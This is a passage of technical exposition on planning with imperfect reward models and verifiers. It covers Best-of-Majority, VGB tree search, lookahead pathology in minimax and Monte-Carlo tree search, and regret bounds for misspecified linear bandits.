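When answers repeat, their frequency is a second source of evidence. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) removes answers that appear too rarely among the N draws, then returns the $k$ remaining answers with the highest scores. The best of these $k$ answers determines the planner's reward. If all good draws in the running example give the same answer, 5,000 draws contain it about 500 times and the overrated answer about five times. A cut-off of 50 appearances almost certainly removes the overrated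 answer.

Di and colleagues assume a single best answer, worth 1, whose base probability is $1/C$. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ be the reward model's error on this answer. With N of order $C$, ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{k}},$$

and no rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

If the best answer survives the filter but is not among the $k$ returned, all $k$ must score at least as high as it does. Each also has a base probability of at least order $1/C$, because it survived the filter. The average squared error is too small for $k$ answers this probable to all have large errors, so at least one has an error of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/k}$ or less. Its true reward is therefore nearly as high as the best answer's score.

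Di and colleagues prove that majority voting, which selects by frequency alone, can have constant regret even with exact rewards, because several wrong answers may each be more common than the right one. Like other forms of pessimism, their filter can remove a correct answer, in this case one that falls below the cut-off. The filter also needs answers that match exactly, such as the final number in a calculation. Nearly every long proof or delivery route would appear only once.

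### Choosing the settings

All these rules need at least one setting whose best value depends on something that the scores do not reveal.

| Rule | Settings besides N | What the best values depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilization | $M$ | Coverage and the reward model's error |
| Soft Best-of-N | $\eta$ | Base probability of the truly best plans and the tilted error |
| InferenceTimePessimism | $\beta$ | Coverage and the average squared error |
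| *Best-of-Tails* | $\tau$, $K$ and $\kappa_0$ | The tail of the scores and the reward model's error |
| *Best-of-Majority* | Frequency cut-off and $k$ | Base probability of the best answer and how many answers the user accepts |

The planner can estimate the normalising constant $\lambda$, the tail index $\kappa$ and the frequency of each answer from its own draws. The other quantities require true rewards, so developers have to tune $\beta$ on prompts with known answers, as they do when choosing N for Best-of-N. Huang and colleagues argue that $\beta$ is easier to tune than N, because the planner can then use as many draws as its budget allows.

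Labelled draws can also bound quantilization's failure rate without any estimate of coverage. Suppose a developer checks 3,000 base draws, each for a different randomly chosen prompt, and finds no failures. With 95% confidence, the base failure rate on such prompts is at most 0.1%, so quantilization with $M=10$ fails at most 1% of the time on average. The same calculation for Best-of-N with 1,000 draws gives an upper bound of 100%.

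## Tree search with wrong scores for partial plans

Best-of-N and similar methods score only finished plans, so one wrong score affects one plan. A process verifier also scores unfinished plans, and each of those scores affects every plan that begins the same way. If a plan consists of 40 choices between two options, a planner that wrongly drops an option at the first step discards about 550 billion plans. Mistakes also accumulate with plan length. A planner with a 1% chance at each step of dropping its last good branch still has a good branch after 100 steps only 37% of the time.

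### The true value of a partial plan

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyse plans that a language model writes in $H$ steps. They give each finished plan a weight $\tau(y)\ge0$ and try to sample from the target distribution

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\tau(y).$$

If correct plans have weight 1 and wrong plans weight 0, the target is the base distribution restricted to correct plans. If $\tau=e^{r^*/\beta}$, it is the best policy under a KL penalty, with the true reward in place of the model's score. The true value of a partial plan is the average weight of its completions:

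$$V^*(y_{1:h})=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\tau(y_{1:H})\mid y_{1:h}\big].$$

With weights of 0 and 1, this is the probability that the base model will finish the plan correctly.

Exact values would make sampling easy. The planner could pick each next step with probability proportional to its base probability times the value of the extended plan. This step-by-step sampling gives exactly the target distribution, because

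$$\pi^*(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})\,\frac{V^*(y_{1:h})}{V^*(y_{1:h-1})}.$$

Suppose a plan has 32 letters, each of which is a, b or c with equal probability, and is correct if it contains no c. Drawing whole plans until one is correct takes about 431,000 draws on average, while step-by-step sampling takes 32 steps.

Developers usually have to learn an estimate $\hat V$ from random completions by least squares. Misspecification, too little data and imperfect training can all make it wrong.

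### Two ways for small errors to cause failure

In the letter example, suppose $\hat V$ is exact except that it is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a. Step-by-step sampling then picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length $H$, while the random variation in their number grows only like $\sqrt H$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for a relative error of $\varepsilon$, the total variation distance from the target grows at least like $\varepsilon\sqrt H$ until it is of order 1. (This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of plans.) With the 10% error, the distance is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

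Every plan the planner produces in this example is still correct, because $\hat V$ is zero for any plan containing c, but the plans are less varied than they should be. Plans of 10,000 letters in which at most half are a's should make up about half of the output, but they make up about one in a million.

Scores that lag by one step can also reduce the reward. Suppose each step is a 0 or a 1, the true reward is the share of 1s, and $\beta=1/H$. Under the target distribution, each step is then 1 with probability 0.73. Let $\hat V$ give each partial plan the true value it had before its latest step. Both options for the next step then have the same score, so step-by-step sampling picks each half the time and earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.73. Each score is within a factor of 1.86 of the true value, and together the scores contain all the information the planner needs.

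Neither failure can occur if the scores are consistent, meaning that each partial plan's score equals the average score of its one-step extensions under the base distribution. If the errors are also at most 10%, the total variation distance stays below 0.44 for plans of any length. Training a verifier by regression does not enforce consistency. Developers can enforce it by training a second language model and deriving the scores from the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's, but such scores may be harder to learn.

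### VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB, which changes step-by-step sampling by sometimes deleting the latest step. It is a random walk on the tree of partial plans. From a partial plan $y$, the possible moves have these weights:

- Deleting the latest step has weight $\hat V(y)$.
- Adding step $a$ has weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid y)\,\hat V(y,a)$.

At each step, the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise chooses a move with probability proportional to these weights. The chance of staying put ensures that the probability distribution of the walk's position converges over time.

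Deleting steps lets the planner use scores that arrive late. In the example with 0s and 1s, when the walk moves on from a partial plan, it deletes the last step with probability 65% if that step is a 0 and 41% if it is a 1.

We can find the walk's long-run distribution by multiplying all the weights at $y$ by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which leaves the move probabilities unchanged. Moving from a partial plan to an extension $u$ and moving back then both have weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)\hat V(u)$. A walk with symmetric weights visits each node in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A finished plan $y$ has only one connection, so its share of the visits is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\hat V(y)$. If the planner uses the true weight $\tau$ for finished plans, they appear in exactly the target proportions, even if the scores inside the tree are wrong. Those scores determine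 how long the walk takes to reach the target proportions. Sinclair and Jerrum introduced a walk of this kind in 1989 to draw random solutions to a problem using approximate counts.

The main theorem assumes true weights for finished plans and requires every other score to be within a factor of $1+\varepsilon_V$ of the true value. After a number of steps of order

$$H^2(1+\varepsilon_V)^4\ln(1/\delta),$$

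ignoring other logarithms, the walk is at a finished plan with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon_V)H)$. The distribution of these finished plans is within a total variation distance of $\delta$ from the target. A planner that restarts the walk until it ends at a finished plan needs about $H^3$ steps. A version that stays longer at finished plans reduces this to about $H^2$, which may be the limit for algorithms like VGB. For 1,000-step plans, that is still a million steps, compared with 1,000 for step-by-step sampling.

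The theorem does not cover a verifier that gives a score of zero to a partial plan with good completions. The walk would never enter that branch. A score that is 1,000 times too low satisfies the assumption but makes the factor $(1+\varepsilon_V)^4$ a trillion. VGB therefore corrects moderate errors, but may not recover a good branch whose score is far too low.

### How accurate the scores need to be

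A further theorem drops the requirement of true weights for finished plans and allows some large errors. For each length, $\hat V/V^*$ and $V^*/\hat V$ must both be at most $1+\varepsilon_V$ on average over partial plans from the target distribution. After about $H^5(1+\varepsilon_V)^6/\delta^4$ steps, VGB gives most plans at least

$$\frac{\delta}{48H(1+\varepsilon_V)^2}$$

times their target probability. The exceptions together have a target probability of at most $\delta$. With 32 steps and $\varepsilon_V=\delta=0.1$, a typical good plan could be about 18,600 times rarer than it should be. This is a weak guarantee, but the factor grows only linearly with length, whereas it can grow exponentially for step-by-step sampling. If a planner can check the true reward of finished plans, it can run VGB many times and keep the best result.

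Standard training does not guarantee this condition, because least squares limits only the average squared error over the base distribution. Suppose only one of the $2^{40}$ sequences of 40 bits is correct. If $\hat V$ is zero for the first 20 steps and exact afterwards, no score is off by more than one in a million. Yet the planner has to try on the order of a million beginnings before it finds a score above zero. In another construction, the scores are wrong only in a branch that has low probability under the base distribution but probability one under the target.

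Long plans built step by step need a stronger assumption than plans drawn and scored as a whole. Huang and colleagues showed that, for plans scored as a whole, a small average squared error under the base distribution is enough for InferenceTimePessimism. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for plans built step by step, a verifier can have a small squared error in $\beta\ln\hat V$ under both the base and the target distribution and still provide too little information for any algorithm to succeed.

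Adding a small constant to every score can help, because then no branch is ruled out. If every score is off by at most $\varepsilon_V$ times the average weight of a base draw, adding that bound to each score satisfies the condition, with $2\varepsilon_V$ in place of $\varepsilon_V$. But when the base model rarely succeeds, this allows only tiny errors.

### Tests on brackets and code

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on Dyck grammars, which generate strings of correctly nested brackets. They trained a small language model on strings with 80% square and 20% round brackets, then asked it to complete a prefix of 16 round brackets. They trained the verifier on 10,000 completions, and the planner had no access to the true rewards. The table covers 3,000 completions per method. "Best of $n$" draws $n$ candidates for each symbol and keeps the one with the highest score.

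| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Step-by-step sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 4 at each step | 86.8% | 79 | 68 |
| Best of 8 at each step | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 at each step | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

VGB was far more accurate than step-by-step sampling, and its answers were just as varied. Greedy selection was slightly more accurate than VGB with eight candidates, but with 32 its accuracy fell and all its correct answers were identical. The momentum version of VGB was about five times faster than the plain version because it changes direction less often. These figures come from one starting point and one verifier, so small differences between methods may not generalise.

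With true rewards for finished strings, VGB's bracket positions were closer to the target than those of step-by-step sampling for all 12 beginnings tested, with an average error of 0.25 compared with 0.39. The momentum version did about as well as step-by-step sampling on this measure. VGB needed 416 steps on average, only about a third fewer for these short plans than the roughly 604 needed to draw whole strings until one was correct.

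In another test, ordinary training produced a verifier whose scores reflected mistakes late. Whether one bit was correct depended on the parity of several earlier bits, which is hard for neural networks to learn, but the next bit revealed any mistake. The verifier first learned the easier check of the next bit. During that phase of training, VGB found correct sequences in less time than step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with sequence length.

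For code, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote test cases for a short Python function, with true rewards given at the end. The lengths of VGB's test cases matched the target better, with an error of 70 versus 92, but there was no clear difference in the types of object or the share of distinct test cases. VGB also had higher accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when the verifier received only the language model's representation of the latest token instead of an average over all generated tokens. In all these tests, VGB stopped at the first finished plan it reached, a shortcut the theorems do not cover.

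### Sampling from a target or finding the best plan

VGB spreads its output over many good plans, while a courier needs only one route. But keeping only the partial plans with the highest values can miss the best plan, even if every value is exact. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with an example, given here for plans of 20 bits. A plan that starts with 0 has reward 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and reward 0 otherwise. Every plan that starts with 1 has reward 1/512. The average reward over completions is therefore 1/1,024 after a first 0 and 1/512 after a first 1. A beam search that keeps up to 512 partial plans drops all those starting with 0 by the tenth step and ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling from the target distribution, which weights plans by their true reward, gives an average reward of at least 1/3.

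The search rule fails here because it uses the average value of a partial plan's completions as a guide to the value of the best one. If each partial plan were scored by its best completion, beam search would find the best plan even if it kept only one partial plan. But random completions do not directly reveal the best completion's value. Rohatgi and colleagues also note that beam search does better than sampling on some other problems.

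*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) considers a planner that wants to reach one correct answer in as few steps as possible and can return to any earlier partial plan. The ideal score for a partial plan is the smallest expected number of further steps. With exact scores, the optimal planner keeps extending its best partial plan until it finds a better one, so it never goes back more than one step. If each of 20 steps has a 50% chance of leading to a dead end, this planner needs 40 steps on average, while starting over after every failure takes about a million attempts.

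Wrong scores can remove this advantage. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that for any permitted percentage error in the scores, there are problems on which every planner needs exponentially many steps. This is compatible with VGB's guarantee because their scores estimate the remaining length of the plan, while VGB's estimate the probability of success. If only one of three options is right at each step, overestimating a remaining length of 1,000 steps by ten is a 1% error, but it corresponds to underestimating the probability of success by a factor of about 59,000.

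If the error is independent each time a partial plan is scored, the planner can average repeated scores and needs only polynomially many steps. But a fixed reward model usually repeats the same error, so in their experiments Azarmehr and colleagues used a Boltzmann rule to choose which partial plan to extend, so that one wrong estimate could not keep the search in a bad branch.

### Lookahead pathology in minimax search

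Lookahead pathology means that a planner makes worse decisions when it searches further. Researchers first found it in minimax search, the classical method for two-player games. Minimax looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions there with an evaluation function, and works backwards on the assumption that each player chooses their best move. Beal and Nau independently discovered games in which deeper search gives worse results. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) found that decisions in an infinite class of games become increasingly random as the search deepens.

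In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Nau (1983) simulated games in which the winner at each final position was random and independent of the others. With five options per move and seven moves left, a search one move deep chose correctly between a winning and a losing move 59.4% of the time. This fell to 53.8% for a search five moves deep. A search six moves deep, which stopped one move from the end, always chose correctly. In similar games where neighbouring positions were close in strength, accuracy rose from 96.9% at a depth of one to 99.8% at a depth of five.

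Wrong scores cause this failure, because minimax with exact evaluations chooses correctly at any depth. Nau also cites a result by Pearl that, in one class of games, the evaluation error must fall by more than half with each extra level to avoid pathology. Pathology disappears from these games if some of them end early at random. In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues also tested real games and found pathological situations in chess endgames, the 8-puzzle and a modified version of the board game kalah.

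### Critical win-loss games

*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) shows that UCT, which applies the UCB1 rule at every node of a tree, can also be pathological. The paper introduces critical win-loss games, in which every position is a win for one of the two players. If the player to move is losing, every move leaves that player losing. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each other move turns it into a loss with probability $\gamma$, the critical rate. At $\gamma=0$, every move keeps the win, while at $\gamma=1$, only one does. Using deep searches by the chess program Stockfish, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9.

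They prove that in games with $\gamma=1$, UCT with a budget of $N$ positions exhibits lookahead pathology if its exploration constant is at least

$$c\ge\sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}},$$

even if it receives the exact value of every position. With a constant this large, the difference between the bonuses of two moves with different numbers of visits exceeds any possible difference between their averages. UCT therefore always tries the less-visited move and builds the tree level by level.

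The average for each move then approximates the share of winning positions below it, and this share quickly becomes almost the same for good and bad moves with depth. With $b$ options per move, the shares $j$ levels down differ by $1/b^j$. For $b=2$, the difference is 1/2 after one level and about 1/1000 after ten.

The difference becomes smaller than the random variation in a half-explored level, though it never reaches zero. For $b=2$, each move and the ten levels below it contain 2,047 positions, and the good side has only 11 more wins than the other. If the search has also explored half of the next level, UCT chooses correctly about 73% of the time. After roughly 200,000 positions, with the last level again half explored, this falls to about 56%. Comparing the exact values of just the two moves would have given the right answer every time.

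The theorem requires a constant of about 8,500 for a budget of 1,000 positions and 190 million for a million positions, whereas UCB1 uses $\sqrt2$. It therefore describes almost uniform exploration and does not apply to UCT with ordinary settings. It doesn't contradict the consistency guarantees for tree search, because those fix the bonus formula and then let the number of trials grow, whereas this theorem needs a larger constant for a longer search.

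This failure comes from combining near-uniform exploration with averaging, as in the test trees of Tolpin and Shimony. If the planner backed up the value of the best move instead of the average, exact scores would give the right choice at any depth. The problem differs from the D-chain, where one good plan is hidden behind many worse ones, because here both players have exponentially many winning endings. The extra exploration that Coquelin and Munos proposed for the D-chain can make decisions worse in critical win-loss games.

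### Experiments with realistic evaluations

Nguyen and Ramanujan also tested smaller exploration constants and imperfect scores. They recorded Stockfish's evaluations of winning and losing chess positions without lookahead, and drew the score of each artificial position from the matching distribution. They generated 500 games per setting, each 50 moves deep, and ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 iterations.

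At $\gamma=1$, more search reduced accuracy for every exploration constant and number of options tested, including in games 200 and 2,000 moves deep. At $\gamma=0.9$, the loss of accuracy was clearest with many options and strong exploration, and at $\gamma=0.5$ it almost disappeared. Evaluations from an Othello program gave similar results, with minor exceptions. Deeper minimax search with the Stockfish scores also reduced accuracy, especially for critical rates of 0.7 and above.

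When Nguyen and Ramanujan replaced these scores with exact values, pathology appeared in the high-exploration runs. This suggests that wrong scores cause the decline under moderate exploration, while very strong exploration can cause it even with exact scores.

The artificial scores could exaggerate the problem because their errors are independent, whereas a real evaluation function tends to make similar mistakes on similar positions. UCT showed little or no pathology in smaller games of the kind that Nau studied, and Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the pathology occurs in real games.

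### True rewards at the leaves

A planner can sometimes observe true rewards for finished plans, for instance from a proof checker or the result of a game. These rewards help most when the search reaches many finished plans and can revisit earlier choices.

| Failure | Main cause | Effect of true rewards at the leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors accumulate in step-by-step sampling | Wrong scores | Corrects only the last step |
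| Late scores give step-by-step sampling no guidance | Wrong scores | Corrects only the last step |
| Beam search drops the branch with the best plan | Search rule | None if it drops the branch before reaching a leaf |
| Deeper minimax search makes worse choices | Wrong scores | Removes the problem once the search reaches the end of the game |
| UCT with moderate exploration gets worse | Wrong scores | Helps only if the search reaches finished games |
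| UCT with extreme exploration gets worse | Exploration rule and averaging | Does not remove the problem, which occurs even with exact values everywhere |

VGB gains more from true rewards than step-by-step sampling does, because it can go back and change earlier steps. In fixed-model search, however, the reward model scores finished plans as well as partial ones. If each finished plan has weight $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, a longer walk brings VGB closer to the KL rule from the previous section, including its bias toward rare, overrated plans.

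## Bandit proofs when true rewards are observed but the model class is wrong

If a planner observes true rewards, it can try a plan and find that it overestimated the plan's reward. With a reward model, it can also learn about many plans from a few trials, whereas UCB1 has to try every plan. If the model class is wrong, however, each trial can give the planner wrong estimates for plans it has not tried.

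### LinUCB

Most theorems about this setting concern linear reward models. Each plan $i$ has a list of $d$ numbers, its features $\varphi_i$, and the model predicts the reward $\varphi_i\cdot\theta$, a weighted sum of the features. For a delivery route, the features could be its length, the number of left turns and the number of traffic lights. The planner uses least squares to fit the weights $\theta$ to all its trials so far.

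LinUCB, which some papers call OFUL, is the standard upper-confidence rule for linear models. Let $x_s$ be the features of the plan tried in trial $s$ and $y_s$ the reward observed. After $t$ trials, LinUCB computes

$$G_t=I+\sum_{s=1}^t x_sx_s^\top,\qquad \hat\theta_t=G_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^t x_sy_s,$$

and picks the plan with the highest value of

$$\varphi_i\cdot\hat\theta_t+\beta\sqrt{\varphi_i^\top G_t^{-1}\varphi_i}.$$

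The second part, the exploration bonus, is small for a plan whose features resemble those of plans with many trials, even if the planner has never tried that plan. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) uses $\beta=1+\sqrt{2\ln n+d\ln(1+n/d)}$ for a search of $n$ trials.

Another way to describe LinUCB is with a confidence set, which contains all the weights that are plausible given the data. LinUCB picks the plan with the highest reward under the most favorable weights in the set. If the rewards really are linear, the set very probably contains the true weights, and the regret is at most of order $d\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms. With $K=100{,}000$ plans, $d=10$ features and $n=1{,}000{,}000$ trials, that gives 10,000, compared with about 316,000 for UCB1's $\sqrt{Kn}$.

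### Why the confidence set can exclude the truth

Suppose the true reward of plan $i$ is $\varphi_i\cdot\theta+\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the part that the linear model cannot represent. Apart from a small effect of the $I$ in $G_t$, the error in the fitted weights is then

$$\hat\theta_t-\theta\approx G_t^{-1}\sum_s x_s\Delta_s+G_t^{-1}\sum_s x_s\,(\text{noise})_s.$$

The noise averages out over many trials, and $\beta$ is large enough to cover what remains. The first sum does not average out, but the confidence set shrinks as if it did.

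Ghosh and colleagues prove that LinUCB can fail in this way with only two plans, whose single features are 1 and 2. This happens, for example, when plan 1 has a reward of −2 and plan 2 has a reward of −1. The model predicts $\theta$ for plan 1 and $2\theta$ for plan 2, so it ranks plan 1 first whenever $\theta$ is negative. In a noiseless search of a million trials, LinUCB starts with plan 2, the better plan. After 56 trials, the data have ruled out every positive $\theta$, and the planner switches to plan 1 for the rest of the search, earning 1 less per trial than plan 2 would. After 10,000 trials of plan 1, LinUCB's confidence interval for plan 2 is about −3.9 ± 0.15, even though all 56 trials of that plan returned a reward of −1.

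### A hidden good plan

This failure extends beyond LinUCB. Ghosh and colleagues prove that every rule with regret of order $d\sqrt n$ on all linear problems has regret that grows linearly in $n$ on some problem where only one plan's reward departs from the linear model.

As in the proof of the Lai-Robbins bound, the argument compares two problems that the planner can hardly tell apart. Suppose a planner has a million trials and a regret of at most 5,000 on every linear problem, including one with 10,000 inferior plans that are each 0.5 worse than the best. The planner can then try inferior plans at most 10,000 times, so at least one of them gets no more than one trial on average. Now suppose that plan's reward is raised above all the others. However long the search, there is at least a constant probability that the planner tries the plan too seldom to notice the change and loses the difference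 on almost every trial.

UCB1 would find the plan because it tries every plan repeatedly. In the construction of Ghosh and colleagues, the number of plans grows like $\sqrt n$, so UCB1's worst-case regret grows like $n^{3/4}$, which is slower than linear. A rule that uses the linear model to skip plans cannot detect a skipped plan whose reward deviates from the model.

Ghosh and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that first tests the model. It tries $d+1$ plans and checks whether their rewards fit a linear function. If they do, it uses LinUCB. Otherwise, it ignores the features and uses ordinary UCB. The regret is of order $d\sqrt n$ when the rewards are linear and $\sqrt{Kn}$ when the departures from linearity are large and widespread. "Widespread" means that a linear function fitted to $d$ plans nearly always mispredicts another plan's reward by at least some fixed amount.

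The test almost always misses a single plan whose reward the model mispredicts. With 10,000 plans and five features, a random sample of six plans includes that plan 0.06% of the time. The test can also reject a harmless model, because it checks whether the predictions are accurate and not whether they rank the best plan first.

### A loss of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per trial

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error of the best linear function over all plans. If the planner were given that function, the transfer inequality would limit its loss to $2\varepsilon$ per trial. Lattimore and colleagues show that a planner that has to learn the function may lose far more. For some set of $k$ plans, every rule has a problem on which its regret after $n$ trials is at least

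$$\varepsilon\,\min\Big\{n,\frac{k-1}{2}\Big\}\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{8\ln k}}.$$

The proof uses the fact that a high-dimensional space contains a huge number of nearly orthogonal directions. Each plan's feature vector points in a different one of these directions. One plan has a positive reward and all the others have zero reward. A linear function whose weights point in the good plan's direction predicts that plan's reward exactly and predicts at most $\varepsilon$ for every other plan. But until the planner tries the good plan, it observes only zeros, which don't help it determine which untried plan is the good one.

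With a million plans and 11,000 features, the square root is about 10. If the best linear function is never off by more than 0.05, the good plan can be worth 0.5, and the planner needs about half a million trials on average to find it. With only 10 features, the square root is 0.29, so the loss that the theorem guarantees is less than $\varepsilon$ per trial. The dimension therefore matters mainly for models with many features, such as a linear layer on top of a language model's internal representation.

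Lattimore and colleagues also give a rule that nearly matches this limit. Phased elimination works in rounds:

1. It selects a small set of plans whose features together cover those of all remaining plans well.
2. It tries each selected plan a fixed number of times and fits a linear model to the results of this round only.
3. It drops every plan whose predicted reward is clearly below the highest prediction.
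4. It doubles the number of trials and starts again.

The regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{dn\ln(nk)}+\varepsilon n\sqrt d\,\ln n,$$

and the rule does not need to know $\varepsilon$. The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from the choice of plans in the first step. Let $\rho(a)$ be the share of trials that go to the plan with features $a$, and let $G=\sum_a\rho(a)\,aa^\top$. Without noise, misspecification changes the prediction for a plan with features $b$ by at most

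$$\varepsilon\sum_a\rho(a)\,\big|b^\top G^{-1}a\big|\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{b^\top G^{-1}b}\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{2d}.$$

The last inequality holds because some choice of shares keeps $b^\top G^{-1}b$ below $2d$ for every plan at once. No such bound applies when the planner sets the shares according to which plans it currently rates highest.

If the planner can observe rewards without noise and accepts a plan slightly more than $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ below the best, it needs at most $4d\ln\ln d+16$ trials, however many plans there are. For $d=100$ features and an error of $\varepsilon=0.01$, about 630 trials are enough to find a plan within about 0.3 of the best. Finding a plan within about $\varepsilon$ of the best can require a number of trials that grows exponentially with $d$.

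*Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) gives a more pessimistic result for planners that must reliably identify the good plans. Once the model's errors can exceed a threshold, which is at most the difference between the best and worst rewards, features do not reduce the minimum number of trials. This result is consistent with the guarantee for phased elimination, which weakens as $\varepsilon$ grows.

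### LinUCB with changing options

Phased elimination needs the same plans to be available throughout the search. When the plans change from trial to trial, as they do for a courier with new addresses each morning, researchers usually use rules like LinUCB. Lattimore and colleagues show that a small model error can then cause LinUCB to incur a large loss.

In a version of their example with errors of at most 0.1, the true weights are (0.5, −0.5). During the first half of a million trials, the planner has only one option per trial, with features (0.1, 0) in odd trials and (0, 0.1) in even ones. The linear rewards would be 0.05 and −0.05, but misspecification reverses their signs, so the planner learns weights close to (−0.5, 0.5). In the second half, it can choose between features (2, 1), worth 0.5, and (0, 0), worth nothing. It predicts −0.5 for the first option, and adding the exploration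 bonus of about 0.37 still leaves the score below zero, so LinUCB picks the second. Trials with zero features don't change the fitted weights, so LinUCB makes the same choice every time and loses 250,000 in total.

The remedy is to add a second bonus for possible misspecification:

$$\varepsilon\sum_{s=1}^t\big|\varphi_i^\top G_t^{-1}x_s\big|.$$

This is the most that errors of size $\varepsilon$ could have shifted the prediction. In the example, it is about 3 for the first option, so the planner tries that option and discovers its true reward. The modified rule has regret of order $d\sqrt n\ln n+\varepsilon n\sqrt{d\ln n}$, but the planner must know $\varepsilon$. In fixed-model search, adding the same allowance to every plan's bonus did not change the choice. Here the allowance is larger for plans that the data cover poorly, and trying such a plan provides new evidence.

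A more complicated variant of LinUCB does not need to know $\varepsilon$. Vial, Parulekar and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes*. The algorithm works through a series of levels with uncertainty limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. At each level, it explores until its uncertainty is below the limit, drops the options that look worse than the best by more than about that amount, and passes the rest to the next level. It explores more than is useful at levels with limits far below $\varepsilon$, but only good options remain by then, so the extra trials lose little reward.

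### Errors that shrink near the best plan

The negative results allow an error of $\varepsilon$ on any plan, including the best. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, study models whose errors are small where they matter most. They call a function $f$ a $\rho$-gap-adjusted approximation of the true reward if, for every plan $x$,

$$|f(x)-r^*(x)|\le\rho\,\big(r^*(x^*)-r^*(x)\big),\qquad 0\le\rho<1,$$

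where $x^*$ is the best plan. The error must be zero at the best plan and may grow in proportion to how much worse another plan is. No plan's error can then be as large as its gap, so $f$ has the same best plan as the true reward. The three-plan example from fixed-model search violates this condition, because plan C was only 0.5 worse than the best plan but had an error of 0.8.

Liu and colleagues prove that LinUCB then has regret of order $\sqrt T/(1-\rho)$ over $T$ trials, ignoring logarithms and the number of features. The key step bounds the loss from misspecification by the regret itself. If $r_t$ is the regret of trial $t$ and $x_t$ the plan tried, the condition gives

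$$r_t\le f(x^*)-f(x_t)+\rho\,r_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_t\le\frac{f(x^*)-f(x_t)}{1-\rho}.$$

The numerator is the regret in a linear problem, and the usual proof for LinUCB covers most of the rest.

That proof still needs the confidence set to contain the weights of $f$, and this requires a very small $\rho$. If the bounds on features and weights and the noise level are all 1, the requirement is

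$$\rho<\frac{1}{8d\sqrt{\ln(1+T/d)}}.$$

For five features and a million trials, $\rho$ must be below 0.0072, so if a plan's reward is 0.5 below the best, the model's prediction for it may be off by at most 0.0036. Even with a single feature, the limit on $\rho$ for a trillion trials is 0.024. Liu and colleagues argue that the dependence on $T$ is mild, since $1/\sqrt{\ln T}$ is still 0.19 for a trillion trials, but the limit also divides this by $8d$.

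*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this requirement with a version of phased elimination. The method allows $\rho$ of order $1/\sqrt d$, however long the search, and keeps regret of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms. If the best plan beats all others by a fixed gap, the regret is only logarithmic. The paper also describes a weaker condition under which the model may misjudge all rewards by the same constant, as a Bradley-Terry model can.

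### The robust region

A model can also be harmless despite large errors near the best plan. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) defines the robust region as the set of true rewards for which least squares ranks the best plan first, regardless of how often the planner has tried each plan.

Their example has two plans with a single feature each, 3 for plan 1 and 1 for plan 2. The model therefore predicts $3\theta$ and $\theta$. If the true values are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the planner has tried the plans $n_1$ and $n_2$ times without noise, the fitted slope is

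$$\hat\theta=\frac{9n_1}{9n_1+n_2}\cdot\frac{\mu_1}{3}+\frac{n_2}{9n_1+n_2}\cdot\mu_2.$$

This is a weighted average of $\mu_1/3$, the slope that fits plan 1 exactly, and $\mu_2$, the slope that fits plan 2 exactly. The choice of trials affects only the weights. The slope always lies between 3 and 6.67 for true values of 20 and 3, and between 6.67 and 18 for true values of 20 and 18. It is positive in both cases, so the model correctly ranks plan 1 first.

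The second case shows that a large error need not matter. Every slope mispredicts at least one of the two values, 20 and 18, by at least 8.5, although the plans differ by only 2. Neither case meets the requirements of Liu and colleagues' theorem for LinUCB. Only a slope of 6.67 matches the best plan exactly. With that slope, the error for plan 2 is 22% of the gap between the plans when plan 2 has value 3, and more than five times the gap when it has value 18.

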